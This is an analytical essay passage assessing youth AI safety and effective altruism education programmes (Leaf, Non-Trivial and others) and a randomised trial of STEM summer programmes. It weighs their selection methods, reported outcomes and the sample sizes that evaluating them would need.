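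Tapatakt's approach has some merit, because machine learning courses also convey attitudes. A pupil who spends a year making models more accurate may absorb the idea that more capable AI is always good without hearing an argument for it. A teacher who leaves safety until later is therefore also influencing what pupils believe. Spotting the flaw in an obvious solution is a real skill too, but the exercise about perfect societies doesn't teach pupils to recognise solutions that work, because every proposal in it is supposed to fail. A teacher could add some proposals that succeed.

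The objection applies more strongly to Patel's project, although nobody on Manifund seems to have raised it. Her pupils are younger, and she relies more openly on prestige. She writes that when global leaders tell a thirteen-year-old that AI safety is the most important problem of our time, moving into research will feel "inevitable". She also says she is already in talks with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A child who chooses a subject because famous people called it important has not learned to judge whether they are right. The contest could make this worse if judges prefer answers that agree with the organisers, because pupils would soon learn which answers earn points.

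Frightening or glamorous lessons can also backfire. Tapatakt collected examples of warnings that did, including anti-war films that helped the army recruit and American prison visits that were meant to scare teenagers away from crime but made them more likely to offend. Tapatakt concluded that warnings should avoid making the bad thing look cool, which is difficult when teaching about an AI capable of taking over the world.

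Both organisers could answer much of the criticism by counting it as a success when a pupil finishes the course unconvinced and can explain why. Patel could devote one round of her contest to the best case against worrying about advanced AI, and Tapatakt's exercise could end with pupils arguing that one of their perfect societies would work after all.

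## Leaf and Non-Trivial, selective courses for teenagers

Leaf and Non-Trivial, two non-profits that teach unusually able teenagers, have progressed much further than Patel or Tapatakt. About 800 students finished their main programmes in the first nine months of 2026. Leaf has also compared the students it accepted with others it narrowly turned away, which few such programmes attempt.

### Two offshoots of effective altruism

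Leaf and Non-Trivial both grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many members consider advanced AI one of the most important problems, alongside pandemics and global poverty. Courses that come out of the movement usually cover AI safety as one of several causes.

Leaf began in 2021 with a residential course for 16 British teenagers, chosen from about 70 applicants (Harris, *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, 2024). Jamie Harris, a former schoolteacher, took over in 2022 and tried several formats, in person and online.

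Peter McIntyre founded Non-Trivial after working at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Non-Trivial started with five-to-ten-minute online lessons on what it called "foundational ideas in EA" (effective altruism). By July 2022 it had received $1 million from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, two funders close to the effective altruism movement, according to EA Forum's *Non-Trivial*. In *Non-Trivial Fellowship*, McIntyre then announced an eight-week online programme in which people aged 14 to 20 would start their own project.

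Non-Trivial later faced a gap of about $360,000 in its 2025 budget because one of its main backers, Good Ventures, had stopped funding high school programmes. Another foundation, Carina Initiatives, now funds both Non-Trivial and Leaf. Non-Trivial has become part of Leaf's legal entity, though the two still run separate programmes.

Leaf has not always made its origins in effective altruism prominent to applicants. According to Leaf's *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (2023), the web pages advertising two of that year's courses did not discuss effective altruism, although its "About" page and list of common questions did. A sixteen-year-old might well apply without opening either. In 2024, Non-Trivial reviewed its own materials to check that students were forming their own views, and as a result it rewrote its worksheets, stopped favouring particular causes when awarding prizes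 and added more criticism of effective altruism. These changes partly answer the charge of indoctrination that critics made against Tapatakt's plan.

### A course on AI risk and a project of one's own

Leaf's course on AI, "Dilemmas and Dangers in AI", first ran for five weeks in February and March 2024. It was free and open to British students in years 11 to 13, mostly aged 15 to 18. Leaf promised tutorials like those at Oxford and Cambridge, and talks by people working on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or permanent collapse. Afterwards, students could apply for up to £1,000 for a project or join a Leaf group taking BlueDot Impact's AI safety courses.

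Leaf also promised help with university applications and Oxbridge interviews. This gave students a good reason to attend even if they had no interest in AI safety, so attendance is weak evidence of how many wanted to work on it.

Leaf ran the AI course alongside courses on mathematics and history. The three drew 1,563 applications in total, and Harris reports that the mathematics course attracted five times as many as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. If those ratios are accurate, about 240 applications were for the AI course. Able teenagers seem to have been more attracted by a favourite school subject than by the dangers of AI, at least in early 2024.

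However, the AI students were keener to continue. About 68% signed up for another Leaf course, compared with 32% of the other students, although some of the 68% were switching to mathematics.

Harris had put far less work into the AI curriculum, yet students were about as willing to recommend the course as they were the other two courses. The average score was 9.0 out of 10. Harris took this as a sign that Leaf could add new courses quickly. But it could also mean that the score hardly depends on the curriculum, in which case Leaf cannot use it to tell which courses teach well.

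In 2026 Leaf offered courses in AI, mathematics, biology and history, each taking about five hours a week. Students do weekly readings and projects and join live seminars with student mentors from Oxford, Cambridge and Ivy League universities, according to a flyer for schools (Leaf, 2026). Most families pay around $200, but students who cannot afford it pay nothing, according to Leaf and Non-Trivial's *2026 impact opportunities for pre-college students*. Boucher had proposed in *Leaf Courses* to cut costs by replacing tutorials for about five students with seminars for 10 to 30.

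Non-Trivial's students do research instead of following a set course. They begin with an introduction called Research Foundations, which they work through mostly on their own and with other students. A smaller group then spends eight weeks on individual projects with a mentor, and can apply for $1,000 grants. At the end, Non-Trivial awards scholarships of $10,000 to three students and at least $2,000 to a few others.

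Students choose their own topics, so many never work on AI safety. None of the seven example projects in Non-Trivial's 2024 review is about AI safety. They include a forecast of dengue outbreaks, a model of how epidemics spread, and a way to clear the atmosphere after something blocks out sunlight. But another team won first prize for a plan to prevent the theft of the most advanced AI models. One of its members had been interested in cybersecurity and finance, and decided after the fellowship to work on AI safety or something equally useful.

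### Entry by puzzle

Applicants to Leaf fill in a form that takes about half an hour, then take a puzzle and personality assessment, according to *Leaf Summer 2026*. Leaf says it selects for talent, agency, altruism and honesty. The students it accepted in winter 2026 scored, on average, at the 91st percentile of adults on the puzzles.

Non-Trivial's admissions are stricter than Leaf's. Its application has included probability, brainteasers and game theory, according to its *Summer program for high schoolers*. In 2026 the median student accepted for Research Foundations scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults.

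When McIntyre announced the fellowship, a reader objected that the puzzle quiz was essentially an IQ test and that its synonym questions were much easier for native English speakers. Non-Trivial's selection does seem to miss some good students. Non-Trivial had initially rejected 23 of the 43 Leaf graduates who moved on to Research Foundations in spring 2026, but changed its mind after seeing their work at Leaf.

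Such strict selection makes it hard to tell how much the courses contribute to students' later success. In 2024 Non-Trivial accepted some students as fellows and gave others, called finalists, a lighter programme. Of those who had reported a university place, 43% of the fellows and 20% of the finalists were going to an Ivy League or global top-ten university. The fellowship may not have caused this gap, because Non-Trivial had picked the fellows as the stronger applicants. They also had higher average scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test (1558 against 1533). With only 37 fellows and 20 finalists in the comparison, the gap could also be due to chance (p ≈ .08).

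### Accepted students against near misses

In 2023, Leaf ran the Changemakers Fellowship for British students aged 16 to 18. It planned a week of talks, workshops and project work in an Oxford college, followed by mentoring (Harris, 2023). The programme was broader than AI safety and covered how to do good on a large scale, for example by preventing human extinction. Leaf received 755 applications for about 50 places.

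Harris already had doubts about residential courses because they take a lot of time and money, and students from the 2022 course had stayed less involved than hoped. Harris and the psychology researcher Michael Noetel therefore compared accepted students with narrowly rejected ones three months later, adjusting statistically for differences between the groups.

Harris wrote in 2024 that the results were "disappointing". The study found some positive changes, but fewer than the money and effort should have produced. Harris guessed that the fellowship was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 course, even though Leaf now had more experience and better applicants. Harris also stopped giving priority to residential courses.

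Leaf has not published the full results, though Harris offered interested readers a 50-page internal document, mostly tables. The public account omits what the study measured, how many students answered and how large the differences were, so its readers can't tell whether "disappointing" means a small effect or an uncertain one.

This design is much better than a survey of satisfied graduates, because students who narrowly missed a place had also heard of Leaf, wanted to go and written a good application. Most of them probably had similar grades and ambitions to the students who narrowly got in. What they are doing three months later is a reasonable estimate of what those students would have been doing without the fellowship.

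But a study of all 50 accepted students also includes those far above the cut-off, and this is where the statistical controls come in. Suppose Leaf marks applications out of 100. The accepted students average 84 and the near misses 76. Three months later, the accepted students rate their interest in working on a neglected problem at 7.0 out of 10, and the near misses rate theirs at 6.2. Within each group, students with ten more marks on the application tend to give a rating 0.5 higher. The eight-mark gap would therefore produce a difference of 0.4 even if the fellowship did nothing:

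estimated effect = (7.0 − 6.2) − 8 × 0.05 = 0.4

Half of the apparent benefit in this invented example comes from selection. Controlling for the marks can remove that half only if they capture whatever made Leaf prefer one student to another. If the selectors also noticed something they didn't record, such as unusual determination, the remaining 0.4 is still too high.

Harris calls the study an experiment, but it was a quasi-experiment because places weren't assigned at random. This leaves several possible sources of error, which could bias the results in different directions.

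- **Earlier courses.** Harris expected some places to go to keen students from Leaf's online courses and from the previous summer. If the study included them, they might have looked better than the near misses anyway. They might also have had less left to gain, and Harris later decided that some of the most promising students had got comparable value from the online courses or Non-Trivial.
- **Rejection.** A student who narrowly misses a place may lose confidence, which would make the fellowship look better than it was. Another may apply to Non-Trivial instead and learn much the same things, which would make it look worse.
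- **Missing answers.** Rejected applicants owe Leaf nothing, so perhaps only the keenest replied. That would hide some of the benefit.

The small sample is a problem regardless of the direction of those errors. With 50 students in each group and no missing answers, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.56 standard deviations, which is medium by Cohen's rule of thumb, but only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect of 0.2. Good controls would improve these chances somewhat, and missing answers would reduce them.

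Sample size matters even more for measuring effects on careers. Leaf's supporters could reasonably argue that the average student is the wrong thing to study, because a fellowship would be worth its cost if it led just one or two brilliant people to a lifetime of important work. A comparison of 50 accepted students with 50 near misses could not detect an effect that small. If none of the near misses entered such a career, at least six of the accepted students would have to do so for the difference to be statistically significant. Three months is also far too soon to measure career choices, though it is long enough to ask students which degrees they are applying for.

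The study therefore gives fairly good reason to doubt that the week in Oxford had a large effect, though it doesn't show that there was no effect. Harris's verdict is more believable because it comes from the fellowship's organiser, who presumably wanted it to succeed. The guess of one-third is weaker evidence. Harris mentions no comparison group for the 2022 course, so part of the apparent decline may have come from measuring the 2023 fellowship more strictly.

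Harris then moved Leaf towards online courses, partly because their students reported changing their university and career plans about as often as the Changemakers had. These reports were not compared with those of rejected applicants, although such a comparison had made the residential look disappointing. Cost is a better argument for the change, because a cheaper course could be worthwhile with a much smaller effect. In early 2024 an online course cost about £250 for each of the most closely supported students who finished, or £40 for each finisher across all levels of support.

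Other programmes could copy the Changemakers design, because all 17 in the audit *Do AI safety talent programmes work* score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. For the result to be useful to others, they would have to publish their survey response rates. Only two of the 17 now do so for the surveys behind their claims. They should also choose which outcomes to measure before the course begins, which none of them had done.

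Leaf could now repeat the study with more students, following 150 applicants just above the cut-off and 150 just below. That would give it a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.32 standard deviations. However, applicants who miss a place can now study the course material on their own, and 657 people finished a course that way in winter 2026. The comparison would therefore now mostly show what the seminars, feedback and certificates add. To measure the effect of the lessons too, Leaf would need to delay access for some applicants, preferably chosen at random.

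### The 2026 cohorts

The table combines figures from Leaf and from the joint report that Leaf and Non-Trivial published in September 2026. The numbers of places Leaf offered are estimates based on its acceptance rates.

| Programme in 2026 | Applicants | Places offered | Finished | Completion rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf courses, winter | 3,901 | about 437 | 320 | 87% |
| Leaf courses, summer | 3,580 | about 483 | 364 | 76% |
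| Non-Trivial, Research Foundations | 3,823 | 532 | 417 | 78% |
| Non-Trivial, fellowship | not given | 137 | 125 | 91% |

In winter, 368 students took up Leaf's offer of a place, and 87% of them earned a certificate. About 73% of everyone offered a place finished. This is still a good result for a voluntary online course that takes at least 25 hours, especially since Leaf had just opened to students outside Britain and some had trouble with time zones.

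The completion rate for the previous cohort, in summer 2025, was 68%. Leaf thought the rise suggested that "something structural changed", and attributed much of it to clearer messages to students and quicker handling of their work. But Leaf had also started charging fees on a sliding scale, and families who have paid may be less willing to let a teenager drop out. The rate then fell to 76% in summer 2026. The gain of 8 percentage points between the two summers is probably a fairer measure of the improvement than the earlier gain of 19.

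Leaf also asks students how far their career plans have changed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 5.1 in winter 2026 and 4.7 in the previous cohort. Leaf presents this under the heading "Career influence grew", which refers to a difference between two groups of students. Each student gave only one rating, so this is not a before-and-after result.

The groups also differed before they started. Leaf says the winter students arrived more open-minded, with fewer committed to one degree, and thinks this probably made them more receptive. The winter cohort was the first to include students from outside Britain, and British schools make teenagers specialise unusually early. Students who haven't chosen a subject can change their plans more easily than those who have already applied for a degree.

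Chance could explain the gap too. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 and everyone who earned a certificate answered, a difference of 0.4 or more would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The average of 5.1 is also slightly below the scale's midpoint of 5.5. The rating doesn't show the direction of the change, so a student who gives up AI research for biosecurity and one who does the reverse could both answer 8.

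Leaf has before-and-after figures from summer 2025. The 119 students who answered the final survey rated the priority of risks from AI at 3.29 before their course and 3.61 after it, presumably out of 5. Their rating for human rights fell from 4.14 to 3.92. These are modest changes towards the priorities of effective altruism, and the students still rated human rights above risks from AI. But the figures cover only about a third of that summer's 367 students, and those the course impressed may have been more likely to answer.

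### Forty alumni out of five hundred

By September 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial had mapped what more than 500 recent alumni were doing. More than 40 of them had a named role as staff member, organiser or fellow in an organisation concerned with effective altruism or AI safety:

40 / 500 = 8%

This is a high share for people mostly still at school or university. The list includes MATS and Redwood Research, which do AI safety research, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. An open record of what alumni do is much better than another survey of what they intend to do.

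However, the 8% is a share of only the 500 alumni who were mapped, and Leaf and Non-Trivial do not explain how they chose or found them. People with impressive jobs are easier to find online, and those who share the organisers' interests are more likely to stay in touch. By 2025, Leaf had more than 3,000 course alumni on its mailing list, including many who had studied alone. If only those 40 out of 3,000 had such a role, the share would be 1.3%. The true share for all alumni is probably between 1.3% and 8%, though it could rise as the younger ones leave school.

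The figure also includes people who work outside AI safety. The list includes Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to charity, and ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global catastrophe. It also includes organisers of student effective altruism groups at Oxford, Bristol, Warwick and other universities, who count the same as full-time researchers. Leaf and Non-Trivial could fix this by giving separate totals for paid jobs, research fellowships and student groups, and by separating AI safety from other causes.

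Even a complete and well-sorted list would not show how many alumni got their roles because of the courses. More than half of the alumni who reported a university were at an Ivy League or global top-ten university, and many of these universities have their own effective altruism groups. A student who scores in the top 0.1% on logic puzzles and applies to a programme about solving the world's problems could easily have joined one of those groups without Leaf or Non-Trivial.

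The alumni record does not show how many of the 40 would have reached similar roles without the courses. Researchers could estimate this by tracing 500 applicants who narrowly missed selection with the same care. If the groups were otherwise alike and 25 of those applicants (5%) held similar roles, the courses would account for about 15 of the 40. If only five did, the courses would account for about 35.

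Some evidence suggests that Leaf's courses reach teenagers who are new to effective altruism. Half of the winter 2026 students said they had come across none of four related sources, including 80,000 Hours and effective altruism, in the previous three months. Only 6.4% had spent more than ten hours with sources like these. The other half, however, had met at least some of the movement's ideas.

The referrals to Non-Trivial are more convincing because they are actions. Of the 43 Leaf graduates who joined Research Foundations in spring 2026, 20 had not applied independently. Leaf calls them "counterfactual finds", which is plausible, though a few might have applied the following year. Leaf and Non-Trivial also say they referred individual alumni to other organisations more than 1,500 times in 2026. They could find out within months how many of these alumni applied and how many got in by asking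 those organisations.

Leaf also measures its impact by newsletter subscriptions. Its winter application form produced about 7,000 for six partners, including 80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety, and Leaf estimates their value to the partners at $32,000 to $75,000. This measure has little to do with teaching, because the applicants subscribed before they had taken any course. Some may also have thought that ticking the box would help their chances, so it would be good for Leaf to state clearly on the form that it makes no difference.

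### Students who feel overwhelmed

A course on human extinction could frighten a fifteen-year-old, and there is little public evidence on whether such courses do. Harris reported anecdotal signs from the 2022 residential that some worries about teaching this material to teenagers had come true, including "some evidence of overwhelmingness". When a reader asked for more detail, Harris replied privately.

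Students can be "overwhelmed" by the difficulty of a course or by distress at its content. A high school student commented under Non-Trivial's launch announcement that other introductory courses in effective altruism were "quite overwhelming" because they contained so much unfamiliar information and so many big words. The student found Non-Trivial's lessons much easier to digest. Shorter lessons would help with that kind of difficulty, but not necessarily with the distress of a student who had understood the material and was losing sleep over it.

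Later statements are more reassuring but not much more detailed. Boucher listed "No major disasters!" among the highlights of Leaf's 2024 courses and said that it took students' wellbeing seriously. In 2026 Non-Trivial stated that it had received no reports of harm from the content, ideology or personal relationships in Research Foundations, through either its feedback forms or its anonymous form. The anonymous form is a sensible precaution because a teenager hoping for a scholarship might not want to complain under their own name.

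Even if all 417 students who finished had answered frankly, zero reports of harm would still be compatible with harm to as many as seven in every thousand. Another 115 students were accepted but did not finish, and anyone who left because the material upset them would be in that group. Some anxious students would also not describe their anxiety as harm, particularly if they had come to believe the danger was real. Surveys would find more of these cases if everyone, including those who had left, answered the same few questions about sleep and worry before the course, at the end and some months later.

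## A randomised trial of summer programmes that followed students through college

The strongest evidence on whether a short programme can change what teenagers later do comes from science and engineering. *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2024) reports a randomised trial of three American summer programmes that followed applicants for seven years. Leaf's comparison for the Changemakers Fellowship lasted three months and did not use a lottery. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial on an AI safety course.

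### Three programmes and a lottery

An elite technical university in the north-eastern United States, which the researchers do not name, ran the programmes to bring more Black, Hispanic and Native American students into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Students started in the summer before their last year of high school, a few months before applying to college. The table describes the programmes as they were in 2014–2016, and its details about the college advice come from the Ford School of Public Policy's *From STEM to earn* (2026).

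| Programme | Main activities | College advice | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks on campus | Courses in maths, physics, life sciences and humanities; visits to laboratories and companies | Personal counselling | About $15,000 |
| One week on campus | An engineering project; laboratory tours | Information sessions | About $2,000 |
| Six months online | Videos, engineering assignments and mentoring; about five days on campus | Online forum | About $2,000 |

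Over three summers, 2,084 applicants passed the first screening and entered the lottery. Their school grades averaged 3.86 out of 4, and their maths scores were about two standard deviations above the national average. The lottery gave 231 applicants a place on the six-week programme, 308 a place on the one-week programme and 472 a place online. The other 1,073 formed the control group. Many in the control group found another STEM summer course, so the trial measures the programmes' effects relative to the alternatives.

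The university wanted all its best applicants to get a place, so in 2015 and 2016 it randomly assigned the highest-ranked applicants to one of the three programmes and the rest to either the online programme or no place. (The 2014 lottery was similar but had three groups.) No lottery compared the campus programmes directly with the control group, so the researchers compared both with the online programme and added the differences. For example, students with a one-week place were 4.6 percentage points more likely than online students to graduate from an elite college, and online students were 9.4 points more likely than the control group. This gives an effect of about 14 points for the one-week programme.

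This assumes that the online programme helped higher- and lower-ranked applicants equally. Cohodes and colleagues found few differences in its effects, although higher-ranked online students gained more elite degrees. If that pattern is real, the 14-point estimate may be slightly too low.

The researchers took the college results from official records, so the results included students who did not answer surveys. This was a big advantage because, in the first survey after the programmes, at least 85% of students in each programme group replied, but only 65% of the control group did.

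### More students at elite colleges

The next table gives the effect of being offered a place, in percentage points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors. Between 77% and 87% of students took up their offers, depending on the programme. "Elite" means the top category in Barron's, an American college guide, and includes the host university.

| Outcome | Control group | Six-week | One-week | Online |
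|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a four-year college in the first year after school | 88% | +2.9 ± 4.9 | +3.6 ± 5.9 | +1.3 ± 3.1 |
| At an elite college in that year | 48% | +16.6 ± 12.7 | +13.4 ± 11.6 | +9.2 ± 6.9 |
| At a four-year college in the fourth year | 78% | +6.9 ± 8.2 | +11.7 ± 9.2 | +2.7 ± 3.3 |
| Degree within six years | 77% | +2.5 ± 7.1 | +8.8 ± 7.4 | +4.0 ± 3.7 |
| Degree from an elite college within six years | 43% | +11.5 ± 12.0 | +14.8 ± 10.6 | +9.4 ± 7.3 |
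| STEM degree within six years | 52% | +11.5 ± 12.3 | +11.5 ± 10.8 | +2.8 ± 4.3 |

The programmes had little effect on whether students went to college, because nearly all of them would have gone anyway. They had a much larger effect on where students went. The six-week programme led more students to attend elite universities, mostly the host university. The other two programmes increased enrolment at both the host and other elite universities.

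Both campus programmes seem to have raised the share of students with a STEM degree from 52% to about 64%, a large effect for a few weeks of teaching, though the margins of error are wide. Cohodes and colleagues call both results statistically significant, but the six-week result passes only a looser test that allows a 10% risk of a false positive. Cohodes, Ho and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Residential versus Online?* that only the campus programmes produced large gains in STEM degrees. When they pooled the two and compared them directly with the online programme, the difference was 8.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9.6. Being on campus probably helped, but chance could still explain the difference.

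Some early estimates were much larger. *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that the six-week programme raised the share of students with a STEM degree after five years by 20 percentage points. That analysis covered only applicants from the first two summers. Including the third summer lowers the estimate to about 10 points. If the estimate from a well-run trial can halve when more students are added, a charity should be very cautious about impressive results from its first few dozen alumni.

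### Predicted pay

Cohodes and colleagues also report that the programmes raised predicted earnings by 3% to 15%. (The abstract says "percentage points", but these are percentages of the control group's predicted pay.) They predicted each student's earnings using the College Scorecard, a government database, which gives the median pay of earlier students from the same college and subject five years after leaving. They did not observe what anyone in the trial earned.

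Predicted pay in the control group was about $100,000. The six-week programme raised it by $12,000 to $15,000, depending on the method, and the online programme by about $7,000. The increase for the one-week programme was only $3,000 to $4,000 and could easily be due to chance.

Suppose the median engineer from one college earns $110,000 and the median from another earns $95,000. If a programme leads a student to choose the first college, her predicted pay rises by $15,000. But the first college may admit people who would have earned more wherever they studied, in which case her actual pay might hardly change. The Scorecard also covers only students who received federal aid. The prediction is a reasonable way to combine changes in college and subject into one number, but it isn't evidence of higher pay.

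### Better applications, but no more interest in science

The programmes seem to have made little difference to whether students planned to major in STEM. In the autumn after the programmes, about 92% of the control students who answered the survey planned to do so, and the figure was about the same for students who had won places. There was weak evidence that the six-week and online programmes made students keener on STEM careers.

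Students' college applications changed much more. In the control group, 32% applied to the host university. The six-week programme raised that share by 46 percentage points, the one-week programme by 40 and the online programme by 35. According to the surveys, students with places on the six-week and online programmes also applied to more of the other elite colleges and were less likely to apply to only one college. Cohodes and colleagues conclude that the programmes worked mainly by teaching students how college applications work and encouraging them to aim higher.

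They tested this by assigning each student the usual graduation rate of the college they first attended. If better colleges explain the gains, these rates should predict them. The prediction was very close for the online programme, where graduation was predicted to rise by 4.2 points and rose by 4.0. It was less accurate for the campus programmes. The six-week programme had a predicted rise of 5.7 points and an actual rise of 2.5, while the one-week programme had a predicted rise of 4.8 and an actual rise of 8.8.

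The change in which colleges students attended also explains little of the one-week programme's effect on STEM degrees. It predicts a rise of only 1 percentage point, about a tenth of the actual rise. That prediction is crude because it uses the share of STEM degrees among all of a college's graduates, many of whom never wanted one. Still, the science teaching, the role models or the friends students made may have helped them keep to their plans to study STEM.

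The host university may also have favoured students it had already taught. Among those who applied there, students from the six-week programme were 14 percentage points more likely than control students to be admitted. The gap was about 11 points when the researchers compared the six-week students only with control students who had attended another STEM summer course, and this smaller gap could be due to chance. An AI safety charity without a university of its own cannot offer this advantage.

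### What this means for courses that try to change minds

Because 92% of the students in the trial already planned to study STEM, that share had almost no room to rise, so the trial doesn't show that a course cannot change teenagers' interests. Interest in AI careers was far lower among pupils at the one-day workshops in Australia and had much more room to rise, but it rose only slightly.

The trial shows that stated interest can be a poor predictor of what students go on to do. About 92% of the control students who answered the survey planned a STEM major, but only 52% of the whole control group had a STEM degree within six years of leaving school. The students who answered were probably keener than the rest, which may account for some of the gap. Even so, these were very able teenagers, and STEM degrees are available at almost any college. A thirteen-year-old who says she wants to work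 in AI safety has a much longer and less obvious path to that goal.

Organisers of AI safety courses could therefore spend more time showing students which universities have relevant research groups, which degrees lead there and how to apply, and could have them start an application before the course ends. Cohodes told the Ford School that changing who enters a field means changing where students apply to college, so the timing of a course matters too. Patel's pupils are several years too young for this, but Leaf's students are about the right age, and Leaf has offered help with university applications.

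This also makes Leaf's results harder to interpret. If its courses do help students reach better universities, the application advice might be the reason, whatever the students concluded about AI. Leaf could test this by offering the advice to a random half of each cohort.

### How far the results carry over

Cohodes and colleagues warn that the programmes might have very different effects, or none, on less well-prepared students. The applicants in the trial had written essays and collected recommendations for the chance to spend part of their summer on science. Even the one-week programme was far more intensive than an hour-long workshop for a whole class, so the trial offers very little support for such workshops.

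The cost is also worth comparing. If an offer did nothing for students who turned it down, the one-week programme cost about $15,000 for each extra STEM degree:

($2,000 × 0.85) / 0.115 ≈ $14,800

The margin of error runs from about $8,000 to more than $200,000. The programme also relied on facilities that the six-week programme already had. Patel's application implies a cost of about $11,100 for each new person in AI safety. Turning an ordinary thirteen-year-old into an AI safety researcher would probably cost at least as much as helping a keen seventeen-year-old finish an engineering degree.

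The trial also followed students only as far as their degrees, so it doesn't show how many of them became scientists or engineers. A trial of entry into AI safety would have to follow students for longer and measure a much rarer outcome.

### How many pupils a careers trial would need

Suppose that 1% of applicants to a course would enter AI safety without it, and that the course doubles this to 2%. The 1% is invented, and is generous for ordinary pupils. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% test, each group would need:

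n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

That means about 4,600 pupils in total, more than twice as many as in the STEM trial, and the comparison would still be between roughly 46 entrants and 23. A trial the size of the STEM one, with half the applicants offered a place, would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the doubling. The next table applies the same formula to other outcomes.

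| Outcome | Without the course | With the course | Pupils in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM degree, as in the campus programmes | 52% | 63.5% | 290 |
| Starting another AI safety course (invented) | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| Entering AI safety, doubled | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| Entering AI safety, doubled from a lower rate | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |
| Entering AI safety, raised by about a fifth | 1% | 1.22% | 36,000 |

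The last row may show the most realistic effect size, because the campus programmes raised the share of students with STEM degrees by about a fifth, but no AI safety charity could run a trial with 72,000 teenagers.

The figure of 2,300 pupils per group holds only if every winner takes up their place and the organisers can find out what every pupil went on to do. If a fifth of the winners stayed away, the rate in the group with offers would be 1.8% instead of 2%, and each group would need about 3,400 pupils. If the organisers could also trace only 70% of the pupils, each group would need about 4,800. Patel's next phase has 1,500 pupils in total. Leaf offered about 920 places across its two rounds of courses in 2026. At that rate, it would need about five years to fill one group of 4,800, and then several more before the last students had chosen careers.

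Leaf could still run a smaller trial, with 200 applicants in each group, to test within a year whether its course raises the share who start another AI safety course from 10% to 20%. Most students who start another course would probably never work in the field, but if the share did not rise at all, a large effect on careers would be hard to believe.
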